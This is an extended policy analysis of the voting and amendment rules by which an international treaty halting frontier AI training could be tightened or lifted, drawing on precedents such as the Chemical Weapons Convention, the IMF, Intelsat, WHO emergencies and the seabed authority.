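The amendment clause of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, *Article XV Amendments*, has a simplified procedure for changes of an "administrative or technical nature", including every change to its lists of chemicals. The Executive Council makes a recommendation on a proposal within 90 days. If it recommends adoption, the proposal counts as approved unless a party objects within another 90 days. An objection sends the proposal to the conference of all parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. An approved change takes effect for every party after 180 days, and no party can opt out.

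The parties first changed the lists in November 2019, according to a statement by the treaty's implementing organisation that China Daily reported. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, had used a nerve agent that was missing from the lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of toxic chemicals in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal the following month. One state objected to each proposal, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), which does not name it. Russia revised its proposal after talks with the other three governments, and the conference adopted both proposals on the same day, 13 months after the first was made. The objections delayed the changes by some months but gave the two sides a reason to negotiate.

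Scher and colleagues cite this clause as a possible model for their AI agreement. A formal amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention fails if a single party votes against it, but the conference can decide by a two-thirds vote that a disputed proposal is technical. This weakness would matter more in a halt treaty that copied the clause, because a majority could get around a cautious state's veto by classifying a higher training threshold as a technical change. The convention excludes some of its most sensitive provisions, such as certain rules on confidentiality, from the simplified procedure for technical changes. A halt treaty could likewise exclude threshold increases.

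### What an opt-out cannot do

If the members of a halt lower the training threshold, a state that opts out can keep training at the old level, and the other members bear the extra risk.

If a majority votes to raise the threshold, a state that opts out can hold its own laboratories to the old limit, but it could do that without opting out. The Montreal Protocol, for example, explicitly allows its parties to take stricter measures than it requires. Opting out does not hold the other members to the old limit, so it protects only the state's choice to keep restricting itself.

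Suppose ten states would each run one large project after the halt, and each project independently has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe. If all ten go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If three opt out, it falls to 6.8%, and those three face the same risk as the seven that went ahead. Each of the three has given up the benefits of its own project to reduce the risk by only about one percentage point. A government that voted to keep the halt might therefore resume training after losing the vote, even though it still believed that everyone should stop.

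With an opt-out, a state could, for example, keep dangerous projects away from its own cities, or slow the loss of jobs if it also restricted foreign models. But the state would gain more from a right to inspect the larger runs in other countries, or to demand a pause if a test found a danger that the treaty had specified in advance.

Formal amendment may give dissenters much stronger protection. Under a default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the old treaty continues to apply between a state that accepts an amendment and one that does not. A state that refused to accept a higher threshold could therefore argue that the others still owed it compliance with the lower one. If that argument succeeded, each dissenter would have close to a veto. The others would no doubt reply that the treaty's amendment clause lets them change the threshold among themselves, so the negotiators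 would need to settle the point in the treaty's text.

### A tenfold increase under each procedure

Suppose the ten members vote eight to two to raise the training threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would again permit new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Assume the eight include a majority of the developing members and a majority of the developed members, and the official notice goes out two months after the vote.

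Under a formal amendment on the Stockholm pattern, eight votes are enough to adopt the increase, but it needs eight ratifications to take effect, so all eight supporters must ratify. If the slowest takes three years, the other seven must wait until it ratifies and then another 90 days.

Under the Montreal procedure, laboratories in all ten states may start larger runs eight months after the vote, unless their own governments forbid it. Under a procedure with a Stockholm opt-out, laboratories must wait 14 months, and the old limit still applies in any state that opts out. Under the chemical weapons procedure, the two opponents can prevent silent approval by objecting, but they then lose the conference vote, and the higher threshold applies to all ten states eight months later.

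| Procedure | When larger runs may begin | Who may carry them out | If the eight lowered the threshold to 10²³ instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | 90 days after the eighth ratification | States that ratified | The two could stay at 10²⁴ |
| Montreal adjustment | 8 months after the vote | All ten | The new limit would bind all ten |
| Stockholm opt-out | 14 months after the vote | All except those that opt out | The two could opt out and stay at 10²⁴ |
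| Chemical weapons technical change | 8 months after the conference votes | All ten | The new limit would bind all ten |

Unless the argument from treaty law succeeds, the two opponents are exposed to the larger runs under every procedure. The opt-out helps them mainly by delaying the runs six months longer than an adjustment would, which gives them time to prepare defences or change other governments' minds.

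### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

Being outvoted on lifting the halt can be worse for a government than being outvoted on tightening it, because the government may face a danger it cannot escape rather than lose some of its freedom to train. This is a reason to make tightening easier than lifting. A council of 15 might let eight members lower the training threshold but require 11 to raise it. Tightening would also have to bind every state, with no opt-out for those that voted against it, because a single state that continued at the old level could cause the harm the others wanted to prevent.

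The risk is that a temporary majority could lower the threshold and a later, larger majority could be unable to raise it again. This seems manageable if governments vote on the evidence. With the 70% reliability assumed earlier, a simple majority would lower a safe threshold by mistake in 5% of votes. Restoring it would require 11 votes, and each attempt would succeed 52% of the time, so with annual votes the mistake would last about two years on average. It could last much longer if governments vote by their interests. Eight states without large AI companies might lower the threshold to hold back the rest, and any five states could then block an attempt to raise it.

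States may therefore refuse to join a halt that others can easily tighten and that they cannot easily undo. The record of the Stockholm Convention supports this objection. China, India and Russia all reserved the right to decide on each new chemical for themselves, and the United States signed the convention but never ratified it. A halt would particularly need the United States and China to join.

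By contrast, nearly every country, including those four, accepted a rule in the Montreal Protocol that lets a majority bind them. But companies found substitutes for most of the chemicals it controls, and developing countries received money and later deadlines. A laboratory that wants to train the most capable model possible has no obvious substitute for a large training run, so governments would probably be less willing to let a majority bind them to a halt.

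Negotiators could make tightening by simple majority more acceptable by making it temporary. Eight of the 15 council members might lower the threshold for a year, after which it would return to its previous level unless 11 voted to keep the lower one. The council could then respond quickly to an alarming test result, but would need broad support to permanently change the limit that governments had agreed to. The expiry would have to apply only to the extra tightening, not to the halt.

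## Should votes be weighted by computing power or great-power status?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept one vote among 150 on when a halt ends. Negotiators could instead give each state votes in proportion to its compute, or give a few great powers a veto regardless of how much compute they have.

### Who has the compute?

The newest estimates, for October 2026, come from *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Of the AI compute supplied since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch based these figures on customs records and domestic production, so they show where the chips are, not who owns or uses them.

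The more widely quoted figures are 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. The first two come from Epoch AI's May 2025 count, which also counted by location but covered only large clusters of AI chips. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, charted them alongside less than 5% for the EU and 5% for everyone else, and The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* was still repeating them in September 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because coverage of China is poor.

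*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent chips remotely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which counts compute by owner, estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data and puts China's share at about 11%.

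| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, by location (May 2025) | About 75% | 15% |
| Chips supplied since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% |
| Chips by owner | At least 71% | About 11%, measured by electrical power |

The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. China's share also depends on whether chips or computing power are counted. It received 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch's data.

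Counting computing power by use would be even harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attempts it for five large developers, but not for countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but presents only the order of magnitude as reliable. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates 4.6 million, including 1 million abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If votes depended on these numbers, each government would have a reason to dispute them.

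The choice of measure would matter even more in the Gulf. Epoch AI lists a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with American companies. Counting computing power by location would give the campus's votes to the United Arab Emirates, while counting it by owner or user might give many of them to the United States. Epoch very roughly estimates that the finished campus, planned for 2030, would have 20 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the current world total at 17.1 million.

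### A share of the votes is not a share of the power

A member with 15% of the votes may have half of the power to decide, or none. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this power by how often a member's vote is decisive. The calculation covers every group of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a group if the group would fall short without it. The member's power is its share of the decisive cases across all members.

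If the familiar figures are used as votes, the United States has 75, China has 15, the European Union has 5, and everyone else, voting as one bloc, has 5. If lifting the halt takes 85 votes, five groups can pass it. Four include both the United States and China, with or without the others. The fifth is the United States, the EU and the rest, with exactly 85 votes. The United States is decisive in all five groups, meaning that none could reach 85 without it. China is decisive in three, because when all four vote yes, the others have enough votes without it. The EU and the rest are decisive once each. Out of these ten cases, the shares of power are 50% for the United States, 30% for China, and 10% each for the EU and the rest.

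| Votes needed out of 100 | United States | China | EU | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50, up to 75 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| More than 75, up to 80 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| More than 80, up to 85 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| More than 85, up to 90 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| More than 90, up to 95 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| More than 95 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With any quota up to 75%, the United States could lift the halt alone. With a quota between 85% and 90%, the result is the same as on the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, and the EU's votes can't change the outcome. If the treaty requires "at least 85%", the other three can outvote China, but if it requires "more than 85%", China has a veto.

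Epoch's newer figures change the result. Suppose the United States has 72 votes, China has 10, and the remaining 18 belong to one bloc. Under the "more than 85%" rule, the United States and China together fall short with 82, while the United States and the bloc pass with 90. China's share of the power drops from half to zero because researchers counted differently. The other countries would probably not vote as one bloc, but China could hardly rely on them to split. If a treaty is meant to require China's consent, naming China in the text would be more reliable than using a formula intended to give it a veto.

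The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, so it describes the voting rule rather than forecasting votes. It can still show that a bargain is bad. In the Korea Times article, Nicolas Miailhe suggests that middle powers pool their resources to gain leverage. If the EU and the rest merged their votes into one bloc of 10, their combined power at a quota of 85% would stay at 20%, while China's would fall from 30% to 20% and America's would rise from 50% to 60%. Pooling would help them only if it led them to build or control more computing power.

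### Votes for money, phone calls and ships

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives votes mainly in proportion to the money each member pays in. Other countries accepted this in 1944 because the United States would supply much of what they expected to borrow. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, but these make up only about 5.5% of the total. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions require 85%, so it can block them alone. When the American share was heading below 20% in the 1970s, members raised the majority needed to amend the Fund's articles from 80% to 85%, which preserved the veto.

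The IMF has been slow to change its voting weights. In 2010 members agreed to shift about six percentage points of total contributions to emerging and developing economies. The US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015, and it took effect the next month. China then had about 6% of the votes and about 15% of the world economy. In December 2023 members approved a 50% increase in contributions that left every member's share unchanged. The IMF's articles also forbid changing a member's contribution without its consent, so a country that has become less important can refuse a cut to its contribution.

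Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, began in 1964 with votes based on usage. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this system in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The founders estimated usage from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. They limited new members to a combined 17%, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

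The United States could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. On certain matters, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

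European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted the American majority partly because the agreement was temporary and committed everyone to negotiate a replacement. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreement, which capped the American vote at 40%, took effect four years later. The United States had expected to lose influence and accepted this because it cared most about the early decisions. Forethought notes that it might not accept a similar loss of influence over AI if it expected its lead to grow.

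Shipping treaties take account of the tonnage each state registers, so states with more than half of the world's tonnage could have overturned the IMO's net-zero framework by objecting. Governments accepted the tonnage test because a pollution or safety rule achieves little if the states that register most of the ships don't enforce it. The weights change easily, because owners can re-register their ships without any government voting on the shift. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of world tonnage, although most of the owners are elsewhere.

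The International Maritime Organization (IMO) had an early dispute over a similar rule, which required its safety committee to include at least eight of the "largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 members did not elect Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, because they considered the ships to be foreign-owned. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960, by nine votes to five, that registered tonnage was the test. A treaty that gave votes to "the states with the most compute" would invite the same argument about foreign-owned data centres in Abu Dhabi, and American cloud companies could move votes between countries by choosing where to build.

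The Security Council gives power by status. If all 15 members vote yes or no, each permanent member has 16.7% of the power on the Banzhaf index and each elected member has 1.7%. The veto that the great powers demanded in 1945 has been the hardest of these arrangements to change, because amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council. UN members have enlarged the Council once, in 1965, by adding four elected seats. Japan, Germany, India and Brazil have campaigned for permanent seats for decades without success.

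### An Intelsat for AI

In January 2026 Forethought drafted a treaty based on the Intelsat model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people. The project would train ever larger models, so it would not be a halt. But members would need its approval to train their own models above 10²⁷ FLOP, which makes the rules for changing that threshold similar to those for relaxing a halt.

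Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Those eight are four close intelligence allies (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the rest would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

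The draft text is less protective than its summary because it omits the founders' test and does not list the 10²⁷ threshold among major decisions. As written, it would apparently let the United States raise the threshold alone.

Even the two-thirds test might not restrain the United States at first. The 23% of shares for sale would be issued in stages, and companies that bought some would get no votes. If the treaty counted only the equity issued at the start, the United States would have 52 of 77 shares, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass the test alone. If it counted all 100 shares, the United States would need nearly every vote of the other eight founders to reach two-thirds, unless it found support elsewhere. Forethought calls the draft unfinished and expects many details to be wrong, so the ambiguity may be an oversight, but a negotiator who copied the draft would have to decide which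 shares count.

Forethought argues for an American majority because the United States could build AGI alone and would not join otherwise. This argument is weaker for a halt. Allies in a joint project gain access to technology they would otherwise lack, so a small vote is better than nothing, but in a halt a small vote is worth little if the largest developer can lift the restrictions by itself.

### Should votes match the power to defect?

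The main argument for weighting votes is that a state with most of the world's chips can ignore a vote it dislikes, and letting 100 small states outvote it may only push it out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues defend their small council on similar grounds. Votes that reflect real power are also more likely to produce decisions that members can enforce.

But the power to break a halt does not rise in proportion to compute. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s needed about 23 days for a training run a hundred times the ban's limit. Those chips are about 0.6% of the world total that Stanford HAI reports. Many states with almost no votes under a compute formula could therefore break the halt if they found somewhere to hide the chips. Compute also doesn't measure skill at building AI. ServerNews reports that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that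 Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

The argument also favors only governments that want to resume, since only they would benefit from defecting. A government without chips that wants to keep the halt gets few votes, even though losing the vote could harm it just as much.

The countries with the most compute may also know the most about whether training is safe. In Nitzan and Paroush's theory, better judges should have more votes, in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that they are right. If a bloc with 5 votes is right 60% of the time, a country would have to be right 77% of the time to merit 15 votes, and 99.8% of the time to merit 75. No government comes close to 99.8% on a question this uncertain. Most of a high-compute country's expertise would also be in companies that would profit from resuming development.

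The most serious objection to weighting votes by computing power is that it gives the most votes to the countries that stand to gain the most from lifting the halt. Companies in those countries would also have years to lobby a single government that could decide the matter, whereas under equal votes they would have to persuade many governments.

Weighting votes by current computing power would also reward stockpiling, since companies could still lawfully buy chips during a halt to run existing models. Suppose China has 15 of the world's 100 units of compute and lifting the halt takes more than 85% of the votes. If the United States installs one more unit, China's share falls to 14.9% and it loses its veto. China would then have to add compute as well to regain it, and the larger stock would make a sudden restart more dangerous.

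Weighting votes by great-power status avoids the need to count chips and the incentive to stockpile them. It also recognises that a state can endanger a halt without having many chips. Forethought mentions that other countries might respond to an American AGI project with cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. Russia has little compute but could make resumption very dangerous if it objected. However, giving vetoes to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would let each of them trade its veto for concessions, and the list of veto holders would probably never change. If the halt continued until a vote ended it, each would also have a reverse veto, meaning that France alone could keep the halt in force.

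### Fixed weights, caps and double majorities

Negotiators could stop the stockpiling by fixing the weights as they stood on a date before talks began. If the date were later, governments would rush to buy chips before it. Fixed weights would soon be out of date, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates. At that pace, a quarter's sales would be six times as large after two years. Countries' shares of new computing power also change. The United States received 60% to 63% of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill.

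A halt treaty could follow the model of Intelsat's temporary agreement by setting voting weights for five years and requiring members to negotiate new ones by then. If they failed, the old weights would continue. That default would favour members that did well in the first negotiation, so some governments might prefer a default of equal votes.

Intelsat's cap of 40% would also limit the largest holder. If the United States had 40 votes and the others divided the remaining 60 in their present proportions, China would have 36 and the EU and the rest 12 each. Under a simple majority, the United States could no longer lift the halt alone, and the other three together could outvote it. Under a two-thirds quota, however, the United States and China would each have a veto, and the other two would again have no power.

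A double majority protects more members because a proposal has to pass two counts. The Council of the European Union usually needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, can approve a proposal with the votes of 60% of its participants, representing 60% of contributions. Its members agreed on this rule in 1994 after developing countries had argued for equal votes and donors for weighted ones. Amending the IMF's articles requires three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes.

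A treaty with 150 members might require both more than 85% of the compute-weighted votes and two-thirds of the states to lift the halt. On commonly cited figures for computing power, the United States and China would each have a veto. Lifting would also need 100 states, so any 51 could block it. The halt could therefore end only with support from both the chip-rich countries and most of the others.

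A double majority makes premature resumption less likely but needless delay more likely, since either group can refuse. It would also give rich governments a reason to buy votes, as the whaling dispute suggests. Because a double majority makes every change harder, it is better suited to loosening the halt than to tightening it.

### Countries that make the chips, and countries that have none

Some countries matter more to AI than their computing power suggests. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that TSMC cannot currently replace. Weighting votes by computing power would give Taiwan and the Netherlands almost no votes. Scher and colleagues would consider adding states with "specific leverage over AI development" to their council, which could include Taiwan and the Netherlands. Forethought would give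 founding seats to four such countries.

Chip-making countries could slow a restart under the proposed hardwired pause, because it would remove the old training chips, but not under the MIRI agreement, which would keep those chips running. These countries are also not neutral, since their companies earn money from AI chips and would probably earn more if the halt ended. Giving them a seat would reward their cooperation more than it would guard against ending the halt too soon.

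Taiwan would be the hardest case because China considers it part of its own territory and would probably reject a treaty that gave Taiwan a state's vote. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group for this reason, though it could join later as an economic area. Taiwan, which has the most influence over chip supply, might therefore have no say in whether to use the chips.

Most countries have neither chips nor chip factories. According to an Oxford University analysis described in Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, only 33 host data centres that can train or run AI, and 24 of those have the kind needed to train advanced models. A strict compute formula would therefore give no votes to about 160 UN members, although a catastrophe could kill their people too. If those who bear a risk should have a say in whether others take it, these countries have as strong a claim to a vote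 as the United States.

A halt also depends on the cooperation of less powerful countries, because a developer could escape it by moving to a country outside the agreement. Nearly all of these countries need to join, admit inspectors and keep large groups of chips off their territory. A government without a vote would have less reason to do so.

These countries would not all vote for caution. Some might want cheaper medicines and faster growth as soon as possible, and some would follow the great power that pays them. Equal votes would also be unfair in their own way, since Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. As a compromise, Forethought's draft divides half of its 10% reserve equally among countries and half by population. India would still get only about 0.9% of the equity if every country qualified, just under the 1% stake that Forethought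 would require for a seat on the governing board. A separate count of states, as in a double majority, would give countries without compute real power to block decisions, while a small share of a weighted vote would mostly give them a share of the profits.

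## Could an independent expert body make the decision?

Under any voting rule, governments may misjudge safety or vote for their own interests. They could instead give part or all of the decision to AI experts. Some proposals already depend on expert judgment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for a halt that lasts until the field of AI has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". A treaty with this aim would have to specify which experts judge whether the field has reached that confidence, and how much weight their judgment carries.

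### Four degrees of delegation

An expert body could have one of four degrees of authority. At the lowest, experts advise and governments vote as they like. The whaling scientists had only this role, and their method has gone unused for more than 30 years. At the second, governments may vote to lift the halt only after the experts find that training is safe, but they can still vote to keep the halt in place. At the third, the experts' decision stands unless governments overturn it. At the highest, the experts' decision is final.

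Suppose an expert body judges safety correctly 90% of the time, each of 15 governments does so 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of lifting when training is dangerous | Chance of lifting when training is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of 15 governments, no experts | 5% | 95% |
| Experts must find it safe, then eight governments must agree | 0.5% | 85% |
| Experts decide, unless 11 governments overturn them | 4.8% | 90% |
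| Experts decide alone | 10% | 90% |

The table omits advice because its effect depends on how closely governments follow it. Of the other rules, a required finding prevents the most premature resumptions, because the experts and the governments would both have to make the same mistake. But governments would get much of their information from the experts. If they copied the experts' conclusion, the last three rules would all give the results in the bottom row.

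### Why give the decision away?

The usual reason for letting an expert body decide is that experts know more, and governments that only ask them for advice may learn little of what they know. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in a 1982 model, which Wouter Dessein extended to delegation in 2002. Suppose the highest safe threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. Governments that know nothing more would pick 10²⁶ and would typically be wrong by a factor of about 14. The experts know the highest safe threshold but favour the developers, so they want one about three times higher.

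If the governments let the experts decide, the threshold ends up three times too high. If they only ask for advice, they will discount the answer, and the experts, expecting this, will exaggerate. In the model, the experts can then credibly convey only whether the safe level is above or below 10²⁵. The governments typically miss the safe level by a factor of about six, which is better than guessing but worse than letting the experts decide.

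In the model, setting the threshold too high is no worse than setting it too low. For a halt, setting it too high could be far worse, so the argument for letting experts decide holds mainly for experts who lean towards caution.

Delegation can also be faster, since a small committee can meet in an afternoon. It can also make governments' promise to keep the halt more credible. Governments might sincerely agree to keep a halt until training is safe, then want to end it early when they face an election or a lobbying campaign. Many countries took control of interest rates away from politicians for a similar reason. But governments lose control over a decision that might affect their survival, and their citizens cannot vote the experts out.

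### Ending a health emergency

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) makes the "final determination" on when an international health emergency ends, after hearing the views of an emergency committee of experts. The current rules are in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). He must apply their definition of an emergency as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Countries with cases can propose ending the emergency and argue for it before the committee, but they have no vote.

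In January 2023 the committee advised keeping the COVID-19 emergency in force, and the Director-General agreed, according to PAHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2023). On 4 May it advised moving to long-term management, because deaths and hospital admissions were falling and most people had some immunity (WHO (2023)). The emergency ended the next day. The Director-General issued a last set of recommendations and could reconvene the committee if things got worse. He also worried that countries were reporting much less data than before. Inspectors in an AI halt might face the same problem if governments expect the halt to end and lose interest in reporting.

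WHO has also ended two mpox emergencies, in May 2023 and September 2025. Both times, the Director-General accepted the committee's advice to end the emergency, according to CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to mpox public health emergency* and *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency*.

The WHO director-general has overridden the committee to start an emergency, which was the more cautious choice. In July 2022 its members could not agree on whether mpox qualified, and he declared an emergency anyway (WHO (2022)). A narrow majority had been against it, and it was the first declaration without the panel's endorsement, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*.

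WHO has ended three emergencies on its experts' advice, which is encouraging but weak evidence that an expert body could decide when to end an AI halt. WHO's emergency recommendations are not binding, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Most governments had dropped their own COVID-19 restrictions well before WHO ended that emergency in May 2023. Ending an AI halt would release companies from a legal ban, so the body making that decision would face much heavier pressure.

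The arrangement also has two flaws that an AI treaty should avoid. The Director-General selects the members of the committee that advises him. He also has powers during an emergency that he lacks at other times (Villarreal 2022), which gives him some reason to prolong it. The head of an agency created to enforce a halt might lose the whole agency when the halt ended. It would be safer to have the finding on safety made by a separate body that will continue to exist whether or not the halt ends.

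### Mining plans that stand unless rejected

The International Seabed Authority uses the third degree of delegation for deep-sea mining beyond national waters. Its Legal and Technical Commission, whose members are experts elected by the Authority's Council, reviews each proposed plan. Under the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), if the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in each of its chambers. If the Council doesn't act within 60 days, the plan normally counts as approved.

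Rejecting a plan is very hard because it takes a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. The Council has 36 members. Three chambers have four members each, drawn from the main consumers of the minerals, the main investors in seabed mining, and the main exporters of the minerals. The developing countries among the other members form the fourth chamber. A majority of a four-member chamber is three, so two members of one chamber can block a rejection that the other 34 members want.

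The Council has so far approved plans only for exploration, but a dispute over commercial mining has shown how much it matters what happens when the Council misses a deadline. Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply to mine can demand that the Council finish its mining regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan anyway. Nauru made this demand in 2021, and the deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations. Governments disagree about whether the clause obliges the Council to approve a plan or only to consider one. The International Seabed Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) still describes adopting the regulations as a future task.

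By 2025 about 40 countries wanted a moratorium or pause. They could not count on stopping a plan that the Commission supported, because rejecting it would take 24 votes in a full Council and a majority in each of the four chambers. Negotiators had written the 1994 rules largely to satisfy the United States, but it never joined the Authority and decided to bypass it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law, and The Metals Company applied within days.

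Negotiators designed the seabed rule to protect investors from a hostile Council, so both the voting rule and the deadline favour mining. Copying it for AI would put the burden on states that want the halt to continue. For instance, if the United States and China formed a chamber of their own, either could block the rejection of a recommendation to resume training. As with reverse consensus, the same structure could instead protect a recommendation to keep or tighten the limit.

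### What would the experts have to answer?

Finke considers a council of AI safety experts that would meet regularly and would have to approve any relaxation of the halt. In one version, the council would estimate the total risk, such as the chance that unrestricted AI development causes human extinction within 25 years, and compare it with the risk under the halt. Finke writes that the agreement should end if the risk is "substantially lower" with the agreement in place, but he presumably means the opposite.

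He objects to this version because governments and experts may weigh harms differently, with one side more worried about mass unemployment and the other about rogue AI. Governments as a group may also be more or less cautious than the council. In either case, governments would feel they had lost some sovereignty and would be less likely to join.

Another problem is that experts disagree about the risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics study each other's arguments for weeks. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither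 group had changed its estimate much.

Suppose a council has six such sceptics and five worried members, and the treaty allows the halt to end if the council's median estimate is below 1%. The median is 0.12%, so the halt can end. If one worried member replaces one sceptic, the median becomes 20% and the halt continues, so the choice of that one member decides the outcome. If the treaty used the average instead, the original council's result would be about 9%, but a single member could move it a long way by naming an extreme figure.

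These surveys are a few years old, and opinions may have shifted as AI has advanced. In 2026, Finke still expected a survey of American and Chinese experts to produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. He thinks views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

In his other version, the council would judge whether researchers had solved technical problems that the governments had chosen beforehand. He compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers those prizes, waits at least two years after publication to see whether mathematicians accept a proof, and a halt could include a similar delay.

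Finke sketches three possible tests. Developers might have to prove mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements, by extracting and checking the algorithms inside it. They might have to show that skilled testers cannot make it produce harmful output. Or they might have to explain its outputs fully, using concepts people can understand.

Each of these tests has a weakness. Many developers treat proofs of safety as unachievable. In one test of resistance to misuse, none of the invited testers got harmful answers to all ten forbidden questions in about 3,000 hours of work. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether they have fully explained a system. Finke does not recommend any of these tests and says that none would be sufficient alone.

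A council would still be more likely to agree on defined questions, because a sceptic and a pessimist can both see whether a system failed a test. The disagreement would move earlier, to when governments chose the tests and decided what passing them proved. That may be an advantage, since nobody would yet know which companies would pass. But the tests could become outdated, so somebody would need the power to add new ones.

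In the end Finke leaves the decision with governments, which would have to accept whatever conditions his new organisation proposed.

### Keeping the experts independent

If one seat can decide the result, governments will fight over appointments. The United States and China might each choose some members and jointly approve the rest. Either could then leave the jointly approved seats empty by rejecting every candidate, so the treaty should let members stay until their successors take office. Long terms that cannot be renewed would remove the incentive to please whoever controls reappointment.

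Experts also need protection from dismissal. José Bustani, the first head of the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty when the United States campaigned to remove him. In April 2002 the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, three years before his term ended. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back. The book treaty would similarly let two-thirds of its council recall the Director-General. A safer rule would allow removal only for misconduct, and only after a court had ruled on the case.

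Governments can also put pressure on an expert body by withdrawing its funding. The United States, for decades one of WHO's largest funders, left the organisation in January 2026. An AI body would be less vulnerable to this pressure if governments paid for its first ten years in advance, or if a fee on registered chips financed it.

Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid than in health or mining. A few companies hold much of the knowledge about the most capable models, and their staff often own shares that could rise sharply in value if training resumed. The law of the sea bars members of the seabed commission from having a financial interest in seabed mining. A similar ban for AI would exclude many of the best-informed people unless they sold their shares. It should also cover jobs that members might take afterwards. Company researchers could still present evidence and answer questions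 without voting.

WHO asks its committee members to disclose intellectual interests as well as financial ones. Nearly every prominent expert on AI risk has taken a public position on it, and some work for groups that campaign for a halt. Excluding them all would leave few people who had studied the subject. Disclosing and balancing these positions seems more realistic, although people could still dispute the balance.

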